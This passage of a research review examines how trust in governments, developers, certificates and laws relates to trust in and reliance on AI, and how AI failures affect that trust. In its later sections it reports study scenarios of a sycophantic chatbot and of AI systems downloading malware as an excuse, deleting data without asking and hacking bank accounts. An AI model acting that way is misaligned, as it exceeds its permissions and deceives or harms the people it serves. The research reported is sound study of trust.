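The answers about rules are more puzzling. Both countries belong to the European Union and are covered by the same AI Act, so Romanians are unlikely to have been describing better laws. Danes may be used to effective public bodies and so demand more of the rules. Or Romanians who like AI may have concluded that the rules must be adequate, in which case trust in AI influenced their opinion of regulation and not the reverse.

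Two countries are weak evidence for any general claim, and the Romanian panel may overstate Romanians' trust in AI because 56 per cent of its members had a degree, compared with 45 per cent of the Danish panel. National averages also can't show how trust in the state and trust in AI are related among individuals. Within Denmark, the people who trust parliament most may well trust AI most, even though Danes as a whole trust AI no more than Romanians do. Still, the comparison is evidence against the idea that a country's public will trust AI merely because it trusts the state. Lucau and colleagues point out that this is compatible with the large coefficient in the 47-country survey, which concerns how institutions handle AI.

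### How closely American ratings go together

Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 American AIMS survey to report how strongly individuals' opinions of AI, companies and governments are correlated. Correlations run from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a person's rating of one can be calculated exactly from their rating of another, and 0 means that the ratings have no straight-line relationship. They measured trust in AI as average agreement with statements of trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI.

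Trust in AI had a correlation of .67 with trust in the AI industry and .62 with trust in governments, which is strong for an opinion survey. But trust in governments had a slightly stronger correlation, .68, with trust in the industry. Governments are supposed to keep companies in check, so transfer of trust between them is not an obvious explanation. It is more likely that some people are more trusting in general, or that respondents tend to choose high or low numbers on every scale.

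The published correlations can be used to estimate each link with the other held constant. Among people with equal trust in the industry, the correlation between trust in governments and trust in AI falls from .62 to about .30. Among people with equal trust in governments, the correlation between trust in the industry and trust in AI falls from .67 to about .43. By these estimates, Americans' trust in AI is more closely tied to their trust in the industry than to their trust in the governments that might regulate it, but the difference is not large.

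The result for governments depends heavily on the question. The .62 correlation comes from one question about how much people trust governments as one part of AI systems. When Bullock and colleagues combined it with two questions about whether governments have the power to regulate AI, the correlation with trust in AI dropped to .39. This implies that the two questions about power had a correlation of only about .2 with trust in AI. Knowles and Richards argue that people will trust AI once they see that enforceable rules are in place. If so, belief in the government's power to enforce rules should correlate more strongly with trust in AI, unless people doubt that the government will use that power.

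A general disposition to trust cannot be the whole explanation, because different kinds of trust went with different views on AI policy. When Bullock and colleagues considered trust in governments, the industry and AI together, Americans who trusted governments more were more likely to support slowing down AI development, while those who trusted the industry or AI more were less likely to support it. People who trust the government seem to see it at least partly as a check on AI.

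### DeepSeek and ChatGPT in China

China offers a better test of transfer because many people there use both domestic and foreign chatbots. Between February and April 2025, Huang and colleagues questioned 405 adults in mainland China who had used at least one Chinese AI product and one international one in the previous three months. Participants rated the Chinese-developed DeepSeek and ChatGPT, which Chinese users usually reach through VPNs or mirror services because of regional restrictions.

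The study measured two kinds of trust in chatbots. Cognitive trust is the belief that a chatbot is reliable and can handle complex tasks. Affective trust is emotional, and covers whether people would share their feelings and ideas with a chatbot and expect it to understand their needs. Respondents also rated their trust in government, both on AI policy and on the conduct of the Party and the government in general. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

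The table shows average trust in each chatbot when trust in government is one standard deviation below average and one standard deviation above.

| Trust in government | Kind of trust | DeepSeek | ChatGPT | DeepSeek's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Competence | 3.36 | 3.38 | −0.02 |
| Low | Emotional | 3.20 | 3.11 | 0.09 |
| High | Competence | 3.81 | 3.62 | 0.19 |
| High | Emotional | 3.68 | 3.25 | 0.43 |

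People with low trust in government rated the two chatbots much the same, while those with high trust clearly preferred the Chinese one, DeepSeek. We would expect this if trust transfers from a government to the companies and products it oversees. DeepSeek may suit Chinese users better for other reasons, such as its command of the language, but people with low trust should then have preferred it too.

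Comparing DeepSeek with ChatGPT helps to separate transfer from a general disposition to trust, because the Chinese government neither endorses ChatGPT nor supervises it in the way it supervises DeepSeek. Between the low and high levels of trust in government, trust in competence rises by 0.45 for DeepSeek and 0.24 for ChatGPT. Trust in the Chinese government should not transfer to ChatGPT, so a disposition to trust could explain about half of DeepSeek's rise. Emotional trust rises by 0.48 for DeepSeek and 0.14 for ChatGPT, so a disposition to trust could explain about 30 per cent of DeepSeek's rise, and transfer or something like it could explain the other 70 per cent or so.

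Huang and colleagues think more than transfer is involved. They compare institutions to a prism, because trust in government may change what a fact means to a user. Someone who trusts the government may take the restrictions on ChatGPT as a warning about safety, whereas someone who doesn't may take them as a sign that ChatGPT is independent. Their results support this idea only for people who trust the government. Among people with low trust, ChatGPT led DeepSeek by a negligible 0.02 on competence and trailed it slightly on emotional trust.

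"Low trust" is also relative here. The average rating for trust in government was 3.67, with a standard deviation of 0.77, so the low level in the table is about 2.9, close to the middle of the scale. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether people who really distrust the Chinese government would favour ChatGPT.

The sample was also unusual in its makeup. The published averages imply that about two thirds of respondents were students, whose mean age was 19. Students and non-students had similar levels of trust, and DeepSeek had an advantage in both groups, but trust in government may not have widened that advantage equally in both. The survey also excluded people who had used only Chinese products, who are probably more typical of the country and may include those most wary of foreign products.

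Each person answered only once, so the researchers could not observe whether a change in someone's trust in government would change their trust in DeepSeek. National pride could raise both, and so could caution. People who are reluctant to criticise the Party in a questionnaire may also prefer to praise a Chinese product, although the researchers made the survey anonymous to reduce this risk. The order of the questions may also have contributed, since a set of questions about the Party and the government comes just before those about DeepSeek in the published questionnaire. The questions about ChatGPT come next, followed by a further section on trust in institutions.

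### Optimism about science

Most of this evidence comes from surveys about AI, so it cannot show how much trust in institutions matters compared with the rest of a person's outlook. The World Values Survey allows that comparison because it covers religion, politics, family and much else. Flanders and Nungsari analysed its responses from 40,960 people in 24 countries and territories. They trained a machine-learning program to predict from people's other answers whether they thought AI was good or bad for humanity.

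The best single predictor was whether people thought that science and technology make the world better or worse. The researchers also ran the analysis ten times for each country separately. This question was among the ten best predictors in at least half of the runs in 20 of the 24 countries. No other question met this threshold in more than five countries.

Its predictive power was modest, however. Given one respondent who thought AI good for humanity and one who thought it bad, the program could tell which was which about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Without the question about science, it still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time, because people's other answers contain much of the same information. The questions about science and AI also both ask whether some technology does good in the world, so some link between them is unsurprising.

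Trust in institutions had a less consistent relationship with opinions of AI. After accounting for people's other answers, the program sometimes predicted a lower opinion of AI for those who had more confidence in the government than their compatriots did, or who had confidence in more political leaders. But a separate analysis used a broader score, which combined confidence in institutions with beliefs that elections are fair and corruption is low. Higher scores were associated with a better opinion of AI in two groups of countries that together included 20 of the 24. The relationship seems to depend on which institution people have in mind, as we would expect if a government can both oversee AI and compete with it.

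Optimism about science did not always go with a favourable opinion of AI. Respondents in Bangladesh, Egypt, Indonesia and Morocco were less optimistic about science than those elsewhere but had the most favourable opinion of AI. Of those who expressed a view, 65.7 per cent called it good for humanity. Many people in some of these countries had not heard of AI or gave no view, so this figure covers only a selected group of respondents.

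These findings fit Giddens's idea that people trust expert knowledge more than the organisations that apply it. Respondents who were comfortable with experts making decisions also tended to think better of AI. But the survey measured views on AI's effect on humanity, so it shows only that a broad faith in progress goes with a good opinion of AI in general. It does not show whether trust in a developer matters when someone uses its product.

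### When distrust favours the machine

The clearest evidence for substitution comes from content moderation, or deciding which posts a website should remove. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied the mental shortcuts people use to judge automated moderators, such as assuming that machines are more accurate and precise than humans or that they cannot make subtle judgements. People who distrusted other humans tended to be more positive about machines. Sundar thinks these people saw machines as "accurate, objective and free from ideological bias", according to Penn State, where he works.

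This finding conflicts with the idea that people have a general disposition to trust, which implies that those who distrust other humans should also distrust machines. In the World Values Survey, people who thought others trustworthy did have a better opinion of AI. The results may differ because of the task. Someone who suspects human moderators of political bias has a specific reason to prefer a machine for that job, while a question about humanity's future doesn't involve choosing between a human and a machine.

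Experienced users of information technology, by contrast, trusted the AI moderators less because they doubted that machines could detect nuances of language. In the 47-country survey, however, people who knew more about AI or had training in it trusted it slightly more. Both results may be right, since understanding how a technology works can raise trust in it for some tasks and lower it for others.

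It isn't clear how far substitution extends beyond moderation. Distrust of other people differs from distrust of a company or a regulator, and giving medical advice is a very different job from flagging posts. A father might accept a dose recommended by a chatbot because he thinks machines make fewer arithmetic mistakes than tired nurses. That would be the same kind of shortcut, but he would be comparing machines with people, not judging the chatbot's developer.

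The World Values Survey contains a hint of substitution on a larger scale. Flanders and Nungsari sorted respondents into 11 types by their values and social position, without using their opinions of AI. The type with the best opinion of AI consisted of secular people with liberal views on private life and relatively weak confidence in institutions and the media. Of those who expressed a view, 62.2 per cent of this type thought AI good for humanity, compared with 56.4 per cent of a type who trusted institutions and joined many civic organisations. But religious people with ordinary ties to institutions were almost as favourable, at 60.6 per cent, and the types together accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in opinion. Flanders and Nungsari say they cannot confirm substitution, because nobody asked respondents whether they wanted AI to replace any institution. They suggest an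 experiment that describes the same AI system either as helping authorities people trust or as replacing decision-makers they don't.

### When institutions adopt AI

An institution's use of AI can also affect how much people trust the institution. In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Social Trust in American Institutions*, Collins and Jones (2023) asked Americans how much they trusted the people in charge of an institution to do what is best for society, on a scale from 1 to 7. Some respondents read only the institution's name, while others also read that it used "Artificial Intelligence systems". Collins and Jones assigned the two versions at random, so any reliable difference between the groups came from the mention of AI.

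| Institution | Trust without mention of AI | Trust when the institution uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Police precincts | 4.53 | 3.73 |
| Hospitals | 4.38 | 4.02 |
| Companies | 3.76 | 3.34 |
| Government agencies | 3.05 | 3.24 |

AI lowered trust in the police by 0.80, in companies by 0.42 and in hospitals by 0.36. Part of the fall may reflect suspicion of anything new. Trust in the police also fell by 0.51 when respondents read that precincts used implicit bias training, which teaches staff about their unconscious prejudices. For companies, the same training lowered trust slightly more than AI did, but mindfulness training did not harm their reputation.

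Government agencies gained slightly in trust when they used AI, although the evidence for this gain is weaker than for the losses. Collins and Jones suggest that Americans may trust their government even less than they trust AI. That would resemble substitution, since AI would raise trust in an institution that people think badly of. A simpler explanation for all four results is that respondents may have blended their opinion of each institution with a lukewarm opinion of AI. This would pull the most trusted institutions down and the least trusted one up, consistent with the averages, which ranged from 3.05 to 4.53 without AI and from 3.24 to 4.02 with it.

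These answers date from July 2020 to April 2021, before ChatGPT, when most people probably had little direct experience of conversational AI. Respondents may have imagined facial recognition when they read about the police and something quite different when they read about hospitals. The size of the penalties may therefore have changed since then.

The direction of influence still matters, because if attitudes toward AI affect trust in institutions, that would help produce the correlations in the other surveys. People may rate AI companies according to how much they like AI. For example, after two years of good answers from a chatbot, a father might come to think well of a developer he had never thought about. A survey would record high trust in both the chatbot and the company, just as it would if he had trusted the chatbot because of the company's reputation.

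## Does a company name, a certificate or a law change how far people rely on a system?

Surveys cannot show whether a good opinion of a company makes people follow its chatbot's advice. Testing this requires experiments in which everyone gets the same answers and only the description of the source changes. Most such experiments recorded only how much participants said they trusted the system, but a few also recorded what participants did.

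### One chatbot with two nationalities

*The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) came close to a full reliance test. In April 2026, 403 American adults debated a chatbot for three rounds. Some read that it was DiscoveryAI, from a new American company, and others that it was ZhengheAI, from a new Chinese company. Everyone actually talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had instructions to argue against the participant's opinion about either government surveillance or social media.

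Before the debate, participants who thought the chatbot was Chinese rated it slightly lower for honesty and concern for users than the other participants did (d = 0.26), but the two groups rated its competence almost identically. The debate moved the average opinion towards the chatbot's side, from 25 to 36 on a 100-point scale, and the label made no detectable difference to the size of the shift. People who thought the chatbot was Chinese did not argue back more or concede less.

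The experiment was large enough to make an effect on persuasion above 0.28 standard deviations unlikely, but it could have missed a smaller one. Liu and colleagues excluded people who could not recall details of the experiment, such as the chatbot's name and country. Ordinary users may pay less attention to where a chatbot comes from, so a label might affect them even less.

Both companies were fictional, so the experiment tested the effect of nationality but not of reputation. Huang and colleagues asked about real products with histories, and found that Chinese users with high trust in their government preferred DeepSeek to ChatGPT. A label might also affect people more when they take medical advice than when they debate an opinion. People can judge an argument about social media on its merits, but a father cannot judge an insulin dose that way, so he has more reason to care who recommends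 it.

Warnings about a chatbot's faults produced a similar pattern. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real dispute or dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to flatter and agree with users. Warnings about the sycophancy or its impact slightly lowered trust in the chatbot's morals (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and in its performance (−0.11 for both), but had little effect on how far people accepted its advice. A notice that the chatbot was an AI did not significantly change the trust ratings.

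### Certificates and seals

An early study, *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), found that labels raised people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it, especially where the stakes were high. It drew on interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302 others, who were sampled to match the census. Interviewees thought that labels could ease worries about privacy and data protection. But participants responded to descriptions of AI systems and did not have to act on any output.

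Later experiments found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Of the kinds of assurance, participants most wanted formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified, but they also understood it least.

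Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, also measured behaviour. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest any part of it. One group had an AI adviser called FinBot with no assurance. A second group read that TÜV, a German certification body best known for checking cars, had certified FinBot, and a third read that a mathematical proof had verified it. A fourth group had a certified human adviser.

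| Adviser | Trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no assurance | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified by TÜV | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Certified human | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly changed trust in FinBot or the amount people invested. On average, people invested about €4,300 more with the verified AI than with the AI without assurance, but individual amounts varied so widely that this difference could easily be chance. An experiment of this size would also usually miss a real effect that small. Participants gave significantly more money to the human than to the AI advisers, and people who read about the proof felt they understood FinBot better. The money was imaginary, so the amounts invested are only a partial substitute for real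 reliance.

The wording may have weakened the certificate's effect. Participants read that TÜV's certification ensured suitable standards and processes but did not ensure that FinBot worked correctly. That caveat is true of many certificates, but companies that advertise a seal have little reason to include it. Tausch and colleagues cite research on online shopping in which a seal for business practices and security led buyers to expect better products. A father who saw "certified" beside a chatbot's name might similarly assume that somebody had checked its advice on insulin.

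Participants may also have assumed that FinBot was safe before they read about any certificate, because it belonged to a bank and people may expect the law to keep banks from offering reckless products. Tausch and colleagues describe a proposed "trust tipping point", beyond which labels have no further effect because people already find the system trustworthy enough. If this is right, a certificate can fail either because people don't care about oversight or because they already assume it exists. Researchers could separate the two by telling some participants that nobody has checked the system. People who had relied on an assumed check should then rely on the system less.

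Experience with a system may also matter more than its certificate. According to OwnYourAI, a vendor's website, an experiment called *Certified But Imperfect* found that certification raised trust before people used an AI system, but that the advantage faded once they had used it. This fits Zucker's distinction between trust based on formal structures and trust based on past dealings, since people who have used a system have less need of a certificate. The website's summary is weak evidence. A certificate may still affect which system people try.

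#### Why small changes in trust are hard to see in behaviour

These experiments do not rule out that trust in the source affects reliance. Among Tausch and colleagues' participants, those who trusted their adviser more tended to invest more (r = .46). The Chinese label lowered one kind of trust by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If trust caused the whole correlation, a similar label should lower investment by about an eighth of a standard deviation (0.26 × 0.46 ≈ 0.12). Experiments with a few hundred people cannot reliably detect a change that small.

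Trust in developers or certifiers could still influence reliance, since the results show only that a sentence or a badge hardly changes that trust. A public scandal or years of good conduct might change it much more, but researchers cannot easily produce either in an online experiment.

### What people say would raise their trust

When asked directly in Gillespie and colleagues' 47-country survey, however, an average of 83 per cent of respondents agreed that they would be more willing to trust an AI system if certain safeguards were in place.

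| Safeguard | Share more willing to trust |
|---|---|
| People can opt out of having their data used | 86% |
| Someone monitors accuracy and reliability | 84% |
| Organisations train staff to use the system responsibly | 84% |
| Humans can correct, override or challenge its output | 84% |
| Laws, regulations or policies govern responsible use | 84% |
| The system adheres to international AI standards | 83% |
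| It is clear who is accountable if something goes wrong | 82% |
| An independent third party assures the system | 74% |

Agreement levels for seven of the eight safeguards are within four points of one another, so the answers hardly distinguish between them. Few people would object to accurate, accountable AI, and respondents give nothing up by agreeing. They also had to predict their own reactions, which people may do badly. In the 17 countries with earlier data, average agreement rose from 72 per cent in 2022 to 80 per cent in 2024, while trust in AI fell. People may want more assurance because they trust AI less, but that would not show that assurance will restore their trust.

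Independent assurance came last, although it is the safeguard closest to a certificate. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) reports that interviewees most liked labels from an unbiased third-party authority. The two results may not conflict, because the survey item did not name the third party, and respondents might have pictured anything from a public laboratory to a firm paid by the developer.

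There is even less evidence on laws. None of the experiments above compared people told that a law covered a system with people told that no law did. Gillespie and colleagues found that people who thought regulation was adequate were much more likely to trust AI (r = .67) and also more inclined to use it, though this link was weaker (r = .45). We would expect this difference if beliefs about the law affect opinions of AI more than everyday habits, but both links are only correlations.

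A law, too, can change reliance only through what people know or assume about it. The share of people aware of any AI law, regulation or policy ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic, which the EU's AI Act covers, to 49 per cent in China. Most Czech chatbot users therefore cannot be relying on the Act itself, although some may assume that such a rule exists. Regulation might still benefit them by making the chatbot's answers safer, even if they don't trust the law.

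### A chatbot run by the US government

On 29 September 2026 the US federal government launched a chatbot on America.gov to answer questions about government services. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that it draws on more than 29,000 official sources and that Google is a technology partner. People who use it may therefore be judging the government, Google or the official sources.

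On 5 October, six days after the launch, YouGov asked Americans about their trust in a federal government chatbot. The question names an operator and a task, which is more than most surveys do. To separate trust in the operator from trust in chatbots, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample about a government chatbot and the other half about one run by Google. The answers would still record only stated trust. The government could also count how many people return to the site or phone an office to check what the chatbot told them.

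Comparing Republicans with Democrats is another way to look for an effect. In *State of the facts 2026* (2026), a survey by the American polling centre AP-NORC, the share of Republicans with a great deal or quite a bit of trust in federal agencies rose from 26 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 to 41 per cent. If trust in a government extends to its chatbot, Republicans should now be more willing than Democrats to use America.gov, and that gap should reverse if the parties' trust in agencies reverses again. If people judge the chatbot mainly by its answers, the gap should stay small.

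America.gov also shows why it can be useful to know who runs a chatbot. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the chatbot at first contradicted some of President Donald Trump's false claims, including about the 2020 election, and then stopped answering certain political questions. This led to speculation that the administration had interfered. Experiments hold the output fixed to isolate the effect of a name, but outside the laboratory, an operator can change what a chatbot will answer.

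### Why regulators need a reason to enforce

Labels and laws help users only if somebody enforces the rules behind them. In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) used evolutionary game theory to model how users, developers and regulators respond to one another. The theory assumes that people copy more successful members of their own group, so nobody has to be perfectly rational or well informed.

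Each user in the model either trusts an AI system and adopts it or does neither. Each developer either follows the safety rules, at extra cost, or ignores them. Each regulator either enforces the rules, which also costs money, or cuts corners. Users gain from safe AI, while unsafe AI benefits them less or harms them. Regulators receive income whenever users adopt AI. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which replays the game with AI agents as players, explains that this money could come from taxes on AI products or from governments spending more on regulation as use grows.

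In the basic version, regulators earn the same income whether or not they enforce the rules. Let *c* be the cost of enforcement, *v* the cost of punishing an offender, *x* the share of users who trust AI and *y* the share of developers who follow the rules. Enforcing the rules changes a regulator's payoff by −*c* − *x*(1 − *y*)*v*, which is always negative. Regulators therefore learn not to enforce them, and developers learn that they can skip safety without being fined, however large the fine. Users all adopt unsafe AI if it still does them more good than harm, and all avoid it if it does more harm than good.

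Alalawi and colleagues then let governments in their model reward regulators for catching unsafe developers. This works while there are offenders to catch. But when developers comply, regulators have no rewards to earn and stop enforcing, so unsafe developers return. In some simulations this cycle repeated indefinitely while users kept trusting AI.

Conditional trust worked best when enforcement was cheap. Users who trust conditionally know each regulator's reputation and adopt AI only if that reputation is good, so a regulator that cuts corners loses the income from adoption. In one set of simulations, that income was 4 units and enforcement cost 0.5. Even if every developer already follows the rules, enforcement pays for itself once more than one user in eight trusts conditionally (4 × 1/8 = 0.5). When enforcement costs 5 units, it cannot pay for itself in such a market, because the income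 is only 4 even if every user trusts conditionally.

Unconditional trust removes this pressure. Regulators keep their income however badly they do their job, so they save the cost of enforcement, and developers no longer have to fear a fine. Users' trust is therefore well placed only if regulators gain by enforcing or lose by not enforcing. It may be enough for some users to be discerning. If one user in five would leave when a regulator cut corners, the regulator in this example would lose 0.8 units and save only 0.5, even if everyone else trusted it blindly.

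#### Users who check developers directly

Many of the same researchers later studied users who watch developers instead of regulators. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as checking less often, and has each user deal with the same developer repeatedly. Some users always adopt the system and never check. Others check every time and stop using the system after an unsafe result. A third kind checks at first, then only occasionally after a run of safe results, much like some of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed.

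Suppose that each use of a system earns its developer 10 units, with safety costing 3 units per use and the fine for an unsafe system being 1. If users trust the system without checking it, the developer earns 9 units per use from an unsafe system and 7 from a safe one, so it has an incentive to neglect safety. Users who check will abandon an unsafe system after the first use. Over ten possible uses, the developer would then earn an average of 0.9 units per use from an unsafe system, compared with 7 from a safe one.

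But when every developer is safe, checking is an expense that never changes what users do, and those who adopt AI without checking get the same benefit without that expense. Others copy them, and once few users still check, unsafe systems become profitable again. Bashir and colleagues conclude that AI becomes both safe and widely adopted only when the penalty for an unsafe system exceeds the cost of making it safe and checking is inexpensive enough for users to do it occasionally. A fine of 4 units would meet the first condition in this example.

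In both models, users learn from bad results, because people who adopt harmful AI do worse and others stop copying them. That assumption is reasonable when the harm is obvious, but less so for mistakes that users never notice. Neither model is based on observations of real users, and Alalawi and colleagues call for real-world tests of their predictions. The models explain how misplaced trust could weaken oversight, but they can't show how common such trust is.

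### Who vouches for the voucher?

People can place conditional trust in regulators only if they know which ones do their job. Certificates face the same objection, because a label can only transfer trust that people already have in the body behind it. Wischnewski and colleagues found that seals raised trust only among people who trusted the issuer, which fits this objection. Shapiro's guardians of trust raise the same problem, since somebody has to check them too.

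Their result may have another explanation, because the researchers could assign seals at random but not people's opinions of the institution that issued them. People who trust certifiers may be more trusting in general, or more inclined to take official marks seriously. To test whether the issuer matters, researchers could show everyone the same seal and tell some participants that its issuer had recently passed a faulty product. Recognition alone is evidently not enough, since TÜV is well known in Germany but its certificate did not significantly change trust or investment.

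*When Life Gives You AI*, a 2026 study of a simulated market in which some AI systems were poor, found that even partial disclosure of the systems' quality could help people choose better ones. But most users could not test a developer's accuracy figures themselves, so a real market would need someone to verify them, and users would have to trust that verifier.

The regress is less damaging if only some people have to follow it. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could tell users which regulators are effective, and their calculations suggest that a minority acting on such reports may be enough to keep a regulator honest. Someone who had never heard of the regulator would then be protected by that minority, but would have no way to know whether it was large enough.

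## Who loses trust when an AI system fails?

In simulations by Alalawi, Bashir and their colleagues, users stop adopting AI that harms them. Real users may also lose trust in AI generally, in the developer or in the regulator. Most experiments on failure have measured trust in the system that failed and in AI generally. Evidence about companies comes mainly from what users did after real events. There is little evidence of either kind about regulators.

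### When people see a system make mistakes

The best-known work on this subject, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), is older than modern chatbots. In its five studies, people watched a statistical program make forecasts, watched a human do it, watched both or watched neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the program's future forecasts or the human's. People who had watched the program were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the program faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

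People also react to errors by generative AI, but more mildly. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five had failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, and won 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Someone who expected the tool to keep failing at the same rate, and cared only about average winnings, would have bid about 45, 35 and 25 cents, a drop of 20 cents rather than 6. Participants had to write the instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted their own skill as much as the tool's.

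Errors on simple diagrams did not lower the bids significantly more than errors on complicated ones. This is surprising, because research quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) found that people read too much into AI failures on tasks that humans find easy.

*Critical or Compliant* (2025) showed people a model's reasoning with mistakes planted in it. Those who spotted a mistake trusted the model much less, while those who missed it trusted it almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound. Even people who know that chatbots make things up do not always trust them less. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 49 per cent of participants said made-up answers had not changed their trust in language models, 20 per cent reported a minor decrease and 31 per cent a significant loss. Some of the last group had probably never heard of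 the problem until the survey showed them an example.

Trust after an error also depends on who corrects it. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), a chatbot called Drew gave people false information, which Drew, a web page or an expert chatbot then corrected. People accepted the correction equally well from all three, but Drew kept its credibility only when it corrected itself. When the correction came from elsewhere, people learned that Drew had been wrong but had no reason to think it had improved.

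### From one system to all AI

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) used 13 studies with 3,724 people to test whether those who learn of one AI failure expect other AI systems to fail too. In one study, participants read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 to 32 hours a week. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm working for Kentucky would be to make wrong calculations, from 1 to 7, and the second group rated a person doing the same work. The average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person (d = 0.36). The difference also appeared for other benefits and among technology workers.

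Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as much alike but know that people vary. To test this, they told some participants that different states hire different contractors to train their algorithms, which therefore have little in common. The rating for the second algorithm fell from 5.28 to 4.64, no longer significantly different from the rating for a person. This suggests that people do not usually think about who made an algorithm, and that when they do, one algorithm's failure has less effect on their trust in others. But the researchers also told participants outright that the algorithms were unlike each other, which alone could have lowered the rating.

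In another of their studies, participants who read about an algorithm's failure rated the chance that another algorithm would fail at 5.14, while those who read about a brand's failure rated the chance that another brand would fail at 4.21. If people thought of an AI system mainly as one company's product, we would expect its failure to affect their view of other systems no more than a brand's failure affects their view of other brands.

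The institution that uses the AI can lose trust as well. In one study, participants read that an algorithm or a person had failed in work to prevent child abuse for the police in Allegheny County. They then rated how much they would trust the police in Rhode Island, who had done nothing wrong, if those police used an algorithm or a person. Average trust was 2.52 out of 7 with the algorithm and 4.02 with the person. Every participant read about a failure before rating the Rhode Island police, so some of this gap may come from a dislike of algorithms in police work rather than the failure. In Collins and Jones's experiment, merely mentioning AI lowered trust in the police.

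When participants read that the second state's algorithm would only assist an official who made the final decision, they rated a wrong decision as no more likely than if a person had done all the work (4.30, against 5.39 for an algorithm alone). Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing trust in overseers, but the overseer was an official who could correct each decision, which a regulator almost never does.

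*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied wrongdoing instead of mistakes. In its second experiment, 684 Americans read about an assistant called Ezal, described as either human or artificial. Ezal either deliberately downloaded malicious software at work, as an excuse for falling behind, or downloaded ordinary software. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely Ezal, AIs in general and humans in general were to do various wrong things.

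| Whom participants rated | After ordinary conduct | After wrongdoing | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ezal the AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | 2.79 |
| AIs in general, after reading about Ezal the AI | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Ezal the human | 2.70 | 5.58 | 2.88 |
| Humans in general, after reading about Ezal the human | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

Participants thought worse of all AIs after one AI misbehaved, but hardly changed their view of humanity after one human did. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. People may instead have already expected a fair amount of wrongdoing from humans, so one more case taught them little. Even after reading about the AI's misbehaviour, they thought AIs were less likely than humans to do wrong. The experiment measured moral judgement, not trust, and did not follow people over time.

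These findings fit Knowles and Richards's view that a scandal at one company damages trust in AI generally. But Longoni and colleagues found that the damage spreads because people think algorithms are alike, whereas Knowles and Richards would attribute it to a belief that oversight has failed. Longoni and colleagues also did their research before ChatGPT was released, and people who now use several chatbots may see bigger differences between them.

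### Who gets the blame

How people divide blame can show whether they see the model and the company as separate. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and an AI system that deleted a business's data. Jurors divided the fault between the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. Thirty-six per cent gave the AI a share at least once. One juror gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting data without asking, and put no separate blame on the company. Another blamed the AI but said it could do only what the company's settings allowed.

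Nguyen and colleagues then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault, and asked the jurors to divide the blame again. If jurors who blamed the AI had meant the company all along, they should have moved the AI's share to the company. In 73 per cent of the cases where a juror had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the user or the victim. Much of this came from jurors increasing everyone's share in proportion, but in 27 per cent of cases the user or the victim received more than a proportional increase would have given them. So at least some people who blame an AI system do not simply mean the company that made it.

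In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI system to make money and it hacked into bank accounts. Participants judged the AI more severely than the user, but they rated only those two, so the experiment cannot show how much they would have blamed a developer. Using AI may also protect companies from some backlash. Longoni and colleagues cite research in which people reacted less harshly to a brand when an algorithm, rather than a person, had caused the harm.

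### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model for the previous 451 days, with GPT-5. Users protested online under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice, and the protests grew larger than before. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026 and used another AI model to sort them by subject.

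The protesters objected to losing a model they liked, so their trust in the model diverged from their trust in its maker. The most common subject, in 15.3 per cent of the posts that Wu could classify, was how OpenAI had handled the matter and whether users could trust the company. Another 14.9 per cent described experiences with GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping the model, 37 per cent mentioned trust, emotional support or the continuity of a relationship, and 29 per cent mentioned users' rights.

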